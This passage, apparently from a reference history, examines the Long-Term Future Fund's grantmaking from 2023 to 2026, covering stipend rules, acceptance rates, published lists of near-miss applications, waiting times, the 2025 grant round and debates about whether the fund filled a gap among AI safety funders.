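Larsen supported the grant anyway. The team had done reasonable work at MATS and had strong references from Colin Burns, who led the work on the original method, and John Wentworth, a well-known alignment researcher. Larsen wrote that the references made him much more excited. He also liked the idea of letting new teams try alignment research and seeing how they did.

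The MATS team's application looks rather similar to that of Zhang's typical applicant from the August post, who has a prominent mentor but a project that does not excite the managers, and who falls just below a bar of 2.5. The team's advantages were two strong references, some early results, and Larsen's view that a slightly better way to detect deception was worth having even if it could not solve the problem. Another manager could reasonably have scored the application lower.

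Joseph Bloom's $50,000 grant was more straightforward, because Larsen liked the research. Bloom had already found some of the circuits, or working parts, inside a small model trained to act in a simple environment, and Larsen thought too few people studied models of this kind. A referee also said Bloom had been among the top three participants in ARENA, a training programme for alignment engineers. Larsen would have preferred him to work in an organisation, but could rely on his existing results and the referee's report. Bloom later received more money from elsewhere, and the AI company Anthropic mentioned his work in a research update.

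Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 to cover half of her pay for two years, while MIRI paid the other half. Habryka had engaged relatively little with her highly mathematical research and had not found anyone who could explain it to him fairly simply. He relied mainly on positive references, and also on comments of hers that showed a deep understanding of the alignment problem. He warned that he had little confidence in his predictions of what the work would achieve.

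The fund also based some grants on work that applicants had done at MATS. Matthew Gray recommended $195,000 for Jessica Rumbelow to start an interpretability organisation, mainly because of her research there on strange words that made language models misbehave. Seven grants in the table, worth $461,480 in total, paid people to continue or build on their work at MATS, which is more than the fund gave the programme itself. Caleb Parikh thought the programme played a vital role, but that participants who did well, unlike interns, had no obvious job to move into.

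Parikh's write-up of a workshop in Japan gives one reason to prefer individuals to established organisations. Conjecture, an AI safety company, asked for $72,827 to bring alignment researchers together with Japanese AI researchers. Parikh liked the plan, but he worried that an organisation with flexible money has an incentive to ask funders to support its most attractive project, and can then spend the money this frees up on something they would like less. A researcher living on a stipend has far less room to do this. Parikh's worry, together with doubts about the company's leadership and about whether the workshop needed the fund's money, led him to treat the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been.

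### How the fund set stipends

People who read the table to decide how much to ask for would have found little consistency. These grants all paid for about a year:

| Grantee | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Luca De Leo | Studying AI safety research and doing related projects | $14,000 |
| Dan Valentine | Moving into technical alignment research | $25,000 |
| Brian Porter | Research and upskilling, to move from academic philosophy | $60,000 |
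| Garrett Baker | Alignment research | $96,000 |
| Chu Chen | Upskilling in technical alignment research | $96,000 |
| Anonymous | Upskilling in technical and general alignment | $110,000 |
| John Wentworth | Research on natural abstraction | $180,000 |
| Alexander Turner | Shard theory and interpretability | $220,000 |

One learner received almost eight times as much as another for the same length of time. Bergal and colleagues include an appendix on how the fund set grant amounts, which Parikh wrote at the request of the fund's lawyers. The manager compared the applicant's request with 70% of industry pay, the fund's usual rate, using salaries where the applicant planned to work. If the two were close, the fund paid the amount requested. If they were far apart, the manager considered changing the amount, based on factors such as the applicant's track record. The chair and the head of EA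 Funds then reviewed the amount.

Suppose that an engineer could earn $120,000 at a local company. The target would be

$120,000 × 0.70 = $84,000.

If she asked for $80,000, she would probably get it. The manager would probably cut a request for $130,000, but was less likely to raise one for $30,000. Differences in local pay explain part of the range in the table. Some of the rest may be because people who asked for little often seem to have received only what they asked for.

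Habryka used the same 70% rule, which he hoped would let applicants work out a fair figure for themselves without much negotiation. He was trying to avoid two problems. If stipends were too low, talented people would go into industry, and if they were too high, the fund would attract people who mainly wanted a well-paid year with little supervision. He also thought that self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. If both rules applied in full to Turner's $220,000, with an allowance of 30%, the implied industry salary is about

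$220,000 / (0.70 × 1.30) = $242,000.

That is high, but Parikh wrote that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year for similar research at an AI company.

The managers did not all agree on these principles. Zhang listed unusually high stipends among the things they argued about in the September 2023 question session he ran. Stipends for graduate students were particularly hard to set. The 70% rule gave them far more than universities normally paid, which would look odd and cost a lot, but paying the academic rate would leave them worse off than other grantees whose work might be less valuable. Zhang added that most of the fund's academic grantees did not want to be professors and had gone to graduate school mainly for the technical mentoring, so the prestige that normally makes up for low academic pay was worth less to them.

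When a reader asked why the fund did not match academic pay, another replied that much of a professor's reward is prestige and tenure, while the fund could offer only money. This is a fair defence of the rule for somebody with an industry offer, but a weaker one for a recent graduate who has never worked in industry, because the manager has to guess what an employer would pay them.

Habryka had begun to doubt the rule after FTX collapsed. He was undecided, but thought it plausible that the fund should cut stipends substantially, accepting the loss of some talented people, so that a sudden fall in donations would do less damage. The lower medians in early 2023 are not enough to tell whether managers had already started cutting stipends, because most grant summaries omit the number of hours and many omit the number of months. Some later rates were still high. In March 2023, one anonymous applicant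 got $48,000 for three months of upskilling and research on AI governance, a higher monthly rate than any learner in the table above received.

### Whether it helped to be known

On 3 August 2023, Rebecca Kagan, a former manager of the fund, commented under Bergal's account of her time as chair that applicants the fund already knew were "much more likely to be funded". She wrote that managers had little time, little training and a fair amount of power, so they relied heavily on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of an applicant. She added that the fund found it easy to support effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong) but was much less likely to notice promising people outside those circles.

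She gave a similar explanation for the number of grants to individuals. It takes a long time to evaluate a new organisation with a large budget, or an unfamiliar theory about how to reduce risk, so busy managers found it easier to fund individuals. Kagan had left because she was overloaded with work on the board of Effective Ventures after FTX collapsed. She did not return, partly because she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision.

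The write-ups support her description of how managers worked. References or the managers' own impressions of a person mattered in the decisions about Bloom, the MATS team, Kosoy and Turner. One person answering questions for the fund wrote that almost all of its grantees were in practice closely involved with the communities around effective altruism and existential risk.

It is harder to say whether this is unfair. A good reference from somebody who has supervised an applicant is real evidence, and a manager with a few hours a week cannot replicate an applicant's experiments. The people who apply also come mostly from the same communities. Parikh looked at how roughly 200 applicants had heard of the fund, and estimated that 50% to 60% heard through effective altruism, including its forum, local groups, events and personal connections. Another 10% to 15% came through programmes such as MATS,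 and fewer than 5% through an online search. Even fair managers will fund few outsiders if few apply. Zhang gave this as the reason the fund had supported few people from developing countries, and said he would like more applications from them.

But Kagan's claim was about the odds for people who did apply, so pointing to a shortage of outside applicants does not address it. Nobody in the thread replied to her directly, though Bergal and Parikh did respond to other commenters about her proposal to hire managers with more time and less expertise.

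Bergal was against it. When less capable people had assessed applications, she had sometimes found that they wanted to reject a grant she thought would be really good, or missed something that made a grant look bad. She could not tell how far to trust their summaries, so she read the full applications herself, even though she was already holding up the fund's decisions. She accepted that another arrangement might be better overall if it was quick enough to make up for somewhat worse choices. Parikh said the fund's experiments with managers it was less excited about had made him less keen to hire more people close to the hiring bar, though he wanted to create junior positions and have more people who could supervise junior staff.

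One commenter had tried something close to Kagan's proposal at SoGive, which had also run a grants programme. Junior staff joined video calls with applicants and wrote up notes, while the most senior people advised at a few important points. SoGive was able to give every applicant feedback. The junior staff could settle many cases themselves, and their seniors rarely disagreed when they wanted to reject an application. Parikh doubted that this would scale, since his impression was that SoGive had handled 26 applicants and the LTFF about 1,000 in a year. He is probably right that calls with every applicant would not scale. Calling only the unknown applicants near the funding bar would have taken much less time, and those were the people the managers had the least information about.

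Kagan also said that managers tended to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of a person or organisation. Zhang, however, said that its evaluations did not play a large role in his own. He did say that he spent less time checking a project for risks to the movement's reputation if Open Philanthropy had already funded it, and that he sometimes asked the foundation for a quick explanation in technical fields.

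The overall acceptance rate later fell from 37.4% to 19.3%, with Zhang and colleagues accepting 159 of 825 applications from May 2023 to March 2024. If Kagan was right, an unknown applicant's chance was lower still. The fund's form asked applicants how they had heard of it, so the fund could have tested her claim by comparing acceptance rates for those who came through the community and those who did not. Parikh's estimate covers only where applicants came from, without separating those who received a grant from those who were refused.

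## Advice to applicants and lists of near misses, 2023 and 2024

In early September 2023, when the funding bar was at or near its peak, nine people from the LTFF answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Zhang openly asked for donations during the session, but many of the questions were about how the fund treated applicants. Two months later the fund published a list of promising applications it had just turned down, and in late 2024 it published a list of close decisions. A payout report came out between the two lists, so readers can compare the advice with another year of grants.

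### What the managers wanted to see

One reader asked what the managers looked for in junior people who wanted grants for independent research on AI governance (the laws, policies and company rules that shape how AI is developed). One manager wanted applicants to have done fairly independent research before and to have access to good mentors, so that they were less likely to lose direction or become depressed. Zhang's August account had shown, though, that the managers could dislike a project even if a mentor supported it. Another manager thought the decision depended heavily on the person and the proposal, and did not see many easy opportunities left in AI governance research. Lawrence Chan was more encouraging. Asked what he would love to fund but rarely saw, he named well-thought-out governance projects first.

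People also asked about projects that would compete with existing ones. One manager was happy to see them, because an existing project is usually a sign that the problem is worth working on, and its approach is unlikely to be the best one. The manager expected applicants to know the earlier work and to explain how theirs would be different or better. If it would be neither, they could argue that the question deserved more years of research than it had received, but they had to say so explicitly. The manager was more hesitant when two groups would get in each other's way, for example by lobbying the same state government for the same rule.

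An applicant could add this in a week by reading the earlier work and writing a paragraph about it, which was not true of the signs of promise Zhang had listed in August.

Applicants could email changes to a proposal, or link to a document that they kept up to date. They could reapply after a refusal if their application had become substantially stronger. Grantees could return money if their plans changed, so someone on an upskilling grant could accept a job halfway through. One manager thought that Effective Ventures, which made the payments, preferred the fund not to make grants below about $2,000, but was unsure of the figure. The fund's next payout report includes six grants below $2,000, one of them $1,702 in December 2023 to attend a meeting on biological weapons.

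### What the managers argued about

Oliver Habryka said that the managers had been too overwhelmed to discuss many grants that year. He guessed that they disagreed most about projects that could cause bad publicity and projects meant to help people reason better.

Other answers in the session Zhang ran were more relevant to independent researchers. Sometimes one manager found a research project exciting while others thought it useless for reducing risk. In other cases nobody found the idea convincing, but the applicant had done useful work before or had endorsements from people who had. Managers differed in how much weight they gave that evidence. One manager gave it a lot of weight for Alexander Turner's $220,000 grant, for example.

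One manager said that two or three people usually rated an application, and more did if it was close to the bar for funding or the stakes were high. This partly protected borderline applicants from one person's taste, though it would have helped less if the first manager to read the application thought it was clearly too weak.

One manager also mentioned that the fund had recently decided to spend nearly all its limited money on alignment, and that nobody had objected. The published grants fit this closely. Of the 25 grants the fund listed from July to September 2023, only two, worth $14,890 together, were outside AI safety, compared with six of 16 in June. Someone who applied that summer to work on pandemics had a much worse chance than the general bar of 2.9 would suggest.

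### Waiting times and feedback

When Nuño Sempere asked about the delays, Zhang called the average wait of about two months "obviously very bad". He blamed the grants on hold and his own choice to put fundraising and public writing ahead of quick replies. Daniel Eth added that a higher bar made managers deliberate longer, because they were now choosing between better projects.

Ryan Carey, a commenter, objected that the application form still promised an answer within eight weeks. He understood that people who had waited longer sometimes had to send several emails to learn what was happening. He thought that if the fund could not manage the basics, donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should perhaps look elsewhere. Zhang called this "very fair". He promised to correct the form and suggested that donors consider Manifund, a funding platform he believed was faster.

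Caleb Parikh disagreed with both. He had heard similar complaints about other funders and did not see how Carey could know that the LTFF was slower than average. Abraham Rowe, who had raised a lot of money for non-profits, guessed that two months was faster than 80% of institutional funders. Parikh agreed that the fund should set more accurate expectations but doubted this would have increased its impact by more than 10%.

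Parikh and Rowe's point about other funders doesn't address Carey's complaint about the eight-week promise, even if they are right. An applicant who reads "eight weeks" may give notice at work or turn down another offer, and an estimate of the fund's impact might not include the resulting harm.

Habryka thought the criticism was unfair because the number of applications had grown about five times over the past one to two years. The monthly averages suggest less growth than that, from 35 in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023:

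90 / 35 = 2.6.

Another commenter replied that growth over eight months to two years was slow enough for the fund to have adapted, perhaps with automatic reminders about deadlines. Zhang answered that the fund already had those. He suspected that managers found it easier to miss a deadline once they had missed one before. Asya Bergal thought the fund should return to fixed rounds if it could not hire more full-time staff, especially a full-time chair, within a few months. The fund had not found a full-time chair by its next payout report. It had stopped looking at applications, and Parikh was interim chair.

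One manager wrote that the fund did a poor job for applicants, rarely giving feedback to those it rejected and giving only limited feedback to those it accepted. Without feedback, a person who scored 2.8, a tenth of a point below the bar, could not tell their result from a score of 0.5. Knowing the difference would presumably have led someone with the higher score to try again and someone with the lower score to reconsider.

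One manager offered general advice to newcomers discouraged by a rejection. He asked them not to overrate his judgement, since the fund was likely to make many mistakes. He said that if they were still excited about their project, it made sense to pursue it in their own time or with another funder's money. They could also earn money to donate. He asked them not to work on making AI systems more capable at a leading laboratory. The advice was kind, and honest about the fund's limits, but the suggestion to carry on unpaid was of little use to somebody who needed a stipend to study full-time.

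A donor named Mckiev asked for a public database of the projects the fund would have supported if it had more money, preferably with their scores. Parikh replied with an invented example and asked if that was what he wanted. Mckiev wanted real projects that donors could pay for directly.

### The November 2023 list

Parikh published *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* under his forum name (calebp, 2023) on 16 November. It gives ten fictional examples representing projects that the fund had turned down because it was short of money. Parikh and Zhang based each example on one to three applications from roughly the previous three months.

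In November, the fund chose its examples from the most promising projects it had refused, whereas in August it had drawn them at random from five budget levels. Parikh warned readers not to mistake the November examples for average rejections. The fund also had a better idea of its monthly budget by then, so it could concentrate on what the next donation would buy.

Seven of the ten were about AI safety research, or about moving into the field:

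| Applicant | Purpose | Length | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineer and chess player with an earlier LTFF grant | Research on a chess-playing language model | Not given | $25,000 |
| Software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies | Move into a technical AI safety job | 6 months | $50,000 |
| Graduate with under three years of professional experience | Explore AI governance in Washington and apply for jobs | 6 months | $40,000 |
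| PhD student with a strong background in theory | Finish the PhD on topics closer to alignment | 16 months | $100,000 |
| Author of several well-received alignment posts | Independent alignment research | 12 months | $130,000 |
| Researcher with two workshop papers and an earlier LTFF grant | Build lie detectors for language models | 9 months | $50,000 |
| Recent master's graduate about to start a PhD | Write a paper on how AI models learn social norms | 4 months | $7,000 |

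These applicants were stronger than Zhang's typical applicant from August. The software engineer had changed careers successfully before, helped to run a local effective altruism group, and asked for half of his previous salary, compared with the fund's usual rate of about 70%. The lie-detector researcher had a paper that placed in the top three of a competition at a leading machine learning conference. His earlier grant had been "fairly successful", though not among the best 5% of the previous year's results, so good work on a first grant was not always enough to get a second. The fund also refused the norms paper, even though it was cheap.

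A reader asked whether the fund ever offered less money to get a project over the bar. If an applicant accepted 80% of the salary requested, the fund would get the same work for less, and each dollar would go further by

1 / 0.80 = 1.25,

or 25%. The answer was that the fund did this fairly regularly, but that a 20% cut often made the grant unattractive compared with the applicant's other options. The software engineer had already offered to give up half his pay, so he may not have been able to go much lower.

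Parikh also wrote that he was seriously considering whether the fund should continue to focus on small projects, which was relevant to people planning to live on LTFF stipends. Over the next four months he wanted to find out how larger, established organisations would spend extra money, partly because he expected evaluating them to take much less effort per dollar.

### Would the list put people off?

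One reader thought the November list would be less discouraging if it included some grants just above the bar. The reply was that those grants looked much like the near misses, because quality no longer dropped sharply around the bar.

The reader accepted this but still wanted to see them. People close to the bar were probably the most important not to discourage, since much weaker applicants would be wasting their time and much stronger ones were more likely to feel confident enough to apply. Someone else replied that most people, including strong applicants, were bad at judging where they stood. Others pointed out that the list was mainly for donors, who needed to know what the fund would do with their money.

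Parikh had raised the problem himself in a footnote, where he worried a little that the list would stop some promising people from applying. On balance he preferred to be transparent, and he directed readers to a post about imposter syndrome. In the comments, the fund advised people to ignore the burden on managers of reading another application, and said it almost always appreciated more applications.

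The critic was right about applicants. Someone like the software engineer could learn from the list that the fund had rejected a similar applicant, but not that it was funding others who looked about the same. If quality really changed little around the bar, the fund could have added three accepted applications to show applicants that their chances were roughly even, without any downside for donors. It is not known whether the list discouraged anyone from applying.

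### Grants from May 2023 to April 2024

In the next payout report, published in June 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported 141 grants worth $5,363,105 for May 2023 to March 2024. The acceptance rate for those eleven months was 19.3%, about half the earlier rate. More frequent desk rejection does not explain the drop, because the managers desk-rejected 153 of 825 applications, or 19%, compared with about a quarter in the preceding period. They accepted 23.7% of the applications they assessed fully, down from 50.0%.

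The funding bar was higher for much of this period. According to Zhang and colleagues, it peaked around September 2023, then fell as donations arrived. It had returned to about its early 2023 level of 2.5 by the time they wrote the report, and they expected it to be more stable in the following months.

The table of grants includes 11 that the fund awarded in April 2024. Six more grants appear only in the write-ups, which makes 128 public grants, and the 13 private ones bring the total to exactly 141. The figures below therefore cover twelve months. The sorting is again this reference's own and follows the same rule as before.

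| Kind of grant | Grants a month, Dec 2022–Apr 2023 | Grants a month, May 2023–Apr 2024 | Grants, May 2023–Apr 2024 | Median | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning or career change | 1.8 | 0.7 | 8 | $7,619 | 1% |
| Both learning and research | 1.8 | 0.8 | 10 | $39,000 | 7% |
| Independent research | 5.6 | 5.6 | 67 | $32,653 | 52% |
| Degree support | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 | $50,000 | 6% |
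| Organisations and programmes | 2.8 | 1.3 | 15 | $61,460 | 23% |
| Not AI safety | 3.2 | 1.9 | 23 | $9,675 | 10% |
| All | 15.6 | 10.7 | 128 | $30,000 | 100% |

The fund made research grants as often as before, but grants that were at least partly for learning fell from 3.6 a month to 1.5. It made 18 such grants, eight in May and June 2023, before the bar rose to 2.9, and ten in the ten months from July. Only three of those ten were for learning alone: a governance internship, a stipend to gain engineering skills, and four months of study on the economic governance of AI. None of the three cost more than $7,700.

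Zhang's account predicted this, and it is much clearer evidence for that account than the ambiguous figures for early 2023. But the managers may not have rejected more learners. Some potential applicants had read in August that people like them were below the bar, and may have decided not to apply. Learning grants also did not recover fully when the bar came down. There were only four from February to April 2024.

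Parikh's doubts about small projects had little visible effect in this period. Organisations and programmes received 23% of the money, the same share as in the previous five months, but in fewer, larger grants. The largest was $272,800 for Apart Research, which runs short research events and fellowships.

The fund made 16 grants, worth about $477,000, for research at MATS or for continuing it afterwards. It had made seven such grants in the preceding 16 months. Some of the increase must have come from the wave of MATS applications that Habryka described in August 2023, but seven of the 16 grants date from March and April 2024, after a later round of the programme. Doing well at MATS had become one of the more common ways for a new researcher to get LTFF money.

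Zhang and colleagues also announced a mild to moderate increase in the standard for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a model step by step. The managers now thought that these projects could find money and jobs elsewhere more easily. At least 28 of the 105 AI safety grants mention interpretability, but an applicant who chose mechanistic interpretability because of that record would have faced the higher standard.

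Few grants went to governance, although Chan wanted more good projects in the area. About ten grants supported individuals working or training in AI governance and strategy. They totalled roughly $180,000, less than 4% of the money. When a reader asked why, the fund replied that it received few applications in the area, that it thought many junior people were better off in established governance organisations, and that it could not easily publicise some of its grants because of effective altruism's reputation.

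### Three people the fund supported

Logan Smith had received $40,000 every six months for two years. His team used sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate the activity inside a language model into parts that are easier to interpret. Anthropic published similar research around the same time, and Zhang believed it later hired some of the independent researchers the LTFF had funded. He considered the work on sparse autoencoders one of the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023.

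A senior researcher who read a draft of Zhang's account strongly disagreed. The researcher thought Anthropic's results were much more valuable because they gave others enough evidence to build on, while the independent results were inconclusive. Zhang found this plausible but felt he lacked the expertise to judge it. Even if the senior researcher is right, the grants seem to have helped some people get hired, which Adam Gleave had described in 2020 as a main purpose of funding individuals.

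Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards a master's degree in computer science at Stanford. Some managers were sceptical of the research he proposed, and they were unsure whether to fund master's degrees at all. They compared him with a MATS graduate close to the funding bar and preferred Mukobi, because he seemed better at choosing directions and motivating himself. They also thought he would have more support at a university than working alone. He later produced several publications, and four of the six PhD programmes he applied to accepted him.

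In August 2023, when the fictional list placed both of its master's students at the lowest level, the fund also gave $115,000 to an anonymous student for a master's in computer science at New York University. The managers clearly had no rule against funding degrees. Both real students planned to do technical AI safety research, while the fictional ones wanted to study philosophy and international security.

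The fund gave Joshua Clymer a much smaller grant, $1,500, to rent computer chips for a test of whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. He had worked on communications and on bringing people into AI safety, but had never done a technical project in the field. He and his co-authors found that the models often did not follow instructions on the hard tasks. The managers liked the grant because it was cheap and addressed an obvious problem. A newcomer who could already run an experiment may have had a better chance asking for computing costs than for a year's living expenses.

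### The grants on hold

The payout report does not identify which grants the fund had put on hold in the summer. The table lists eight grants from August, eight from September and 19 from October. The October increase followed Zhang's announcement on 13 September that the fund was no longer very short of money, so the managers probably approved some of the held applications soon afterwards.

Two October grants of $14,880 each funded a study that Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas had already done. The two may have done the work while waiting for a decision, or they may have applied late.

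The fund had also hoped to pass good applications to other funders. Zhang and colleagues counted "at least 2" such referrals over the whole period, which is very few if 40% of the grants above the bar had been on hold. Some applicants must have found jobs or other money in the meantime. The fund accepted 159 applications and paid 141 grants. It paid $927,445 less than it recommended, and the difference may include grants that people no longer needed as well as payments still on their way.

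Money may not have been the main limit for long. From October 2023 to February 2024, the public grants in the table averaged about $319,000 a month. Adding every private grant and every undated write-up to those five months would raise this to only

($1,594,289 + $849,904) / 5 = $489,000.

That was less than half the monthly spending planned in the August appeal, although donors had provided most of the money by December. Part of the match may have arrived late, or good applications may have become rarer. The managers may also have lacked the time to assess applications, which seems likely because the fund had just lost its chair. This may have delayed applicants that winter more than a lack of money did. Spending on the listed grants then jumped to $1.1 million in March 2024.

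Because the fund had lowered its bar, Zhang and colleagues advised donors to treat the ten examples in the November list as projects it would now narrowly accept. Two grants from early 2024 support this. Philip Quirke received $61,000 in February for six months of study to speed up his move into AI safety, and Dillon Bowen received $30,000 in March for a similar six-month transition. Both applicants resemble the software engineer whom the fund had refused a few months earlier. Anyone like that engineer who had given up after reading the November list had reason to apply again, but the advice appeared only in a bullet point in a payout report.

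### The late 2024 list

The Long-Term Future Fund published its third list, *The grant decision boundary*, in late 2024. Its nine fictional examples represent applications that the managers had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. The fund did not explain how it chose the examples or how many real applications it combined in each. The list gives more detail about the fund's decisions after April 2024 than EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which contained 1,591 grants from all its funds between 2017 and 2025 but no rejected applications.

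Six of the nine examples pay for research on AI safety or governance:

| Applicant | Purpose | Length | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher published at major machine learning venues | Independent research on deception in language models and their understanding of time | 6 months | $60,000 |
| Expert in international law | Finish a book on governing catastrophic risks from AI | 4 months | $25,000 |
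| Podcast-style interviewer who had led research teams | Study how alliances form in AI governance, with academic mentors | 8 months | $40,000 |
| Three researchers with peer-reviewed papers | Build a test of how strongly language models pursue goals | 3 months each | $65,000 |
| Industry researcher published at major machine learning venues | Replace parts of an interpretability tool with readable programs, at weekends | Part-time | $6,000 |
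| PhD student published in major journals | Study how predictable AI systems are | 3 years | $175,000 |

None of the nine examples is an upskilling grant. The August list included learners at four of its five levels, and two of the November applicants wanted time to find a way into the field. By late 2024, all six applicants in the table had produced research of some kind. This is consistent with the grants made since July 2023, though nine examples are too few to show that the fund had stopped considering learners.

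The fund did not reveal which of the nine examples it had accepted, and a commenter could not tell whether it had refused them all. The confusion was reasonable, because the introduction mentions both acceptances and rejections, while the closing appeal to donors describes the examples as "at or just below" the threshold.

Nothing in the descriptions distinguishes likely acceptances from likely refusals. Nearly all the applicants have a publication record. The amounts range from $6,000 to $175,000, and the smallest request is not obviously the best. Perhaps the managers knew something decisive about each applicant and removed it to protect the person's identity. But the examples are so similar in quality that chance could have decided many of the real cases.

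To see how much chance could matter, suppose that three managers score each application, that individual managers typically differ by about one point, and that the bar is 2.5. The average of three scores then varies by about

1 / √3 = 0.58

from one set of managers to another. An application that would average 2.3 if a very large number of managers scored it would pass about 36% of the time, and one that would average 2.7 would fail just as often. The one-point spread is invented, and managers who discussed an application first would probably differ less. Still, a person whom the fund narrowly refused should not have concluded that the people it narrowly accepted were better.

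The fund mixed acceptances with rejections, which dealt with the objection that a list of rejections discourages people. But it did not say which were which, so applicants could not learn what made an application succeed. The commenter also asked whether these applicants would have succeeded if they had requested 10% to 25% less, and whether the fund often paid for a smaller version of a project. A reader of the November list had wanted a public competition to predict which applications the fund would accept, so that people could estimate their chances and improve their proposals before applying. The fund would have had to release many real applications along with its decisions.

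## The 2025 grant round and the fund's replacement in 2026

In December 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund returned to reviewing applications in rounds, three and a half years after it had dropped deadlines. Linch, calebp and Habryka (2024), in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, set a deadline of 15 February 2025. (Linch and calebp are the forum names of Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh.) The fund promised answers by 31 March and expected to pay out most of the money by 30 April.

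They called the change a trial and hoped it would let the managers reset the funding bar while donations were changing quickly, show donors more clearly what their money had bought, and let applicants know when to expect an answer. In 2023, Asya Bergal had recommended the same change if the fund could not hire more full-time staff.

Applicants to the round could predict when they would get an answer, but the wait was not necessarily short. Someone who applied on the last day would wait 44 days, two days longer than the limit the fund had set itself for all decisions in 2021. People already in the queue could wait much longer. The managers aimed to reply to all of them before 1 February, but expected to defer most of the promising applications to the round. Someone who had applied on 1 November 2024 and was deferred would wait 150 days even if the fund kept to its schedule.

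The round had a fast track for urgent requests, with a substantially higher bar. A link in the announcement led to an error page on the day of publication. Parikh fixed the link, but on 14 February, a day before the deadline, a reader found it broken again and asked how else to use the fast track.

A bigger problem was that, for much of the application period, the application form stated that the fund could not make grants ending after 31 August 2025. Since most of the money would arrive in April, this limited stipends to four or five months. Anyone who wanted a year of research funding and believed the form would have asked for much less, or not applied. Parikh announced on 11 February that the fund had just lifted the restriction. One reader still saw the old date on the form three days later, and another reported on the day of the deadline that the restriction now applied only to the EA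 Infrastructure Fund. Linda Linsefors asked what had caused the restriction, but none of the managers answered her in the thread.

### What the round invited

The invitation was nearly as broad as those of 2020 and 2021. Linch and colleagues wrote that the fund often supported independent researchers and writers, new research projects, young organisations, event organisers and "promising individuals seeking career transitions". They expected the clear majority of successful projects to be about AI.

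In late 2024, one of the managers told donors that the fund had been making fewer grants to people at the very start of their careers, and would probably make fewer still. The manager said it now preferred people who were successful in mid-career, or who already had enough training to do useful work. The manager's example of the second group was MATS participants, more than two-thirds of whom usually applied to the fund. This fits the grants made after July 2023 and the nine examples in *The grant decision boundary*, none of which is an upskilling grant. A newcomer who read only the invitation would have learned that career changers were welcome, but not that the least experienced applicants had become less likely to get money.

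The day before the deadline, Parikh, posting as calebp (2025) in *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round (closing on Saturday)*, listed the work he particularly wanted to see. His list included:

- explaining the dangers of AI to the public;
- protecting AI systems in ways that he did not expect AI companies to bother with;
- getting useful safety research out of a powerful AI system that is working against its users;
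- new organisations in need of their first money;
- career transition grants for people considering any of the above;
- areas that Open Philanthropy had recently stopped funding.

Parikh's offer to career changers was narrower than the general invitation because it applied only to particular kinds of work. He added that other managers had different interests, so applicants shouldn't read much into his not mentioning a topic.

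He also wrote that there had never been a better time to work on AI safety, partly because funders were willing to pay for projects. In December he had signed an announcement that money for many promising projects had become scarcer and less flexible. Both statements could be true if the shortage was mainly outside AI safety, but together they would have given applicants little help in judging the bar for funding. When asked for a longer post on his claim, Parikh replied that he endorsed only a weak version of it.

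### What happened after the deadline

The fund does not seem to have reported publicly whether it met the March and April dates, how many people applied, or how high its funding bar ended up. When a reader asked about the next round, calebp said it would probably be "sometime next quarter". The fund does not appear to have announced a second round. The application form was supposed to stay open either way, and the fund still had pending applications when it closed.

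The grants database is also largely inconclusive. In April 2026, EA Funds said the database covered 2017 to 2025, so it listed no 2026 grants from any of its funds. That could mean publishing was delayed rather than that grantmaking had stopped, since the fund's reports had been late before.

The fund's overall total does at least put a ceiling on its later activity. EA Funds counted a little over 820 LTFF grants from 2017 to 2026. Take away the 327 made from January 2022 to April 2023, the 141 made in the following twelve months, and the 61 made in the rounds that the fund reported in April 2019, April 2020 and May 2021:

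820 − 327 − 141 − 61 = 291.

If the fund had made all 291 of these grants between May 2024 and August 2026, it would have averaged about 10 a month. The true average must be lower, because the 291 also include all the other grants from before 2022. (If EA Funds left private grants out of its total, the maximum is about 13 a month.) The fund made about 20 a month in 2022 and early 2023, so the managers approved far fewer in its last two years. The total cannot show whether they had less money, fewer good applications or less time.

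### Did the fund fill a gap?

The manager who told donors about the shift away from beginners did so as part of a larger argument that no other funder did all the jobs the LTFF did. The fund paid for technical safety research outside the big AI companies. It also helped people change careers, supported researchers who could criticise those companies without risking their salaries, moved quickly into new areas, and funded projects that others found too strange.

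Other funders left these gaps open. Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety work were usually between the high hundreds of thousands and the low millions of dollars. Some newer programmes were short-lived or also had large minimum grants, and one explicitly excluded research on catastrophic risks. Manifund accepted small projects, but applicants had to make their case in public, with no guarantee that anyone with money to give would evaluate their project.

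The manager put the smallest useful budget at well over $1 million a year. At a typical stipend of $100,000, that sum pays for

$1,000,000 / $100,000 = 10 years of one person's work.

It would support five to ten people in training or changing careers and two to five full-time independent researchers if divided about equally. This is more an illustration than a derivation, with no explanation of why five researchers would be enough to influence a field and two would not.

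The published grants best support the claim about technical research. In the year to April 2024, the fund made 67 grants for independent research, with a median of $32,653, far below the size Open Philanthropy usually considered. There is less support for the claim about careers. Only 18 grants that year were at least partly for learning, and they accounted for 8% of the money. The manager agreed that MATS and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, now did much of this work. A commenter suggested leaving most career grants to Open Philanthropy, which had its own programme for people early in their careers, so that the LTFF could concentrate on what Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund.

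The fund's role as a counterweight to AI companies is harder to judge. It paid people who had no obligations to those companies. But Zhang believed that Anthropic had later hired some of them, and the manager acknowledged that people hoping for a job at a company may be reluctant to criticise it. Researchers on six-month stipends with no promise of renewal often hope for such a job.

The fund had a poor record on speed. Applicants had waited about two months on average in 2023, and the manager conceded that response times varied. In the same argument, the manager counted year-round applications as an advantage over funders that opened only periodically, but at about that time the fund itself went back to grant rounds.

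The manager also recalled serious talks in January 2022 about closing the LTFF and letting another organisation do its main jobs. Most of the proposed replacements had failed early, disappeared soon after they started, or done something narrower. The manager therefore thought the fund should continue until robust replacements existed.

### Why the managers closed it

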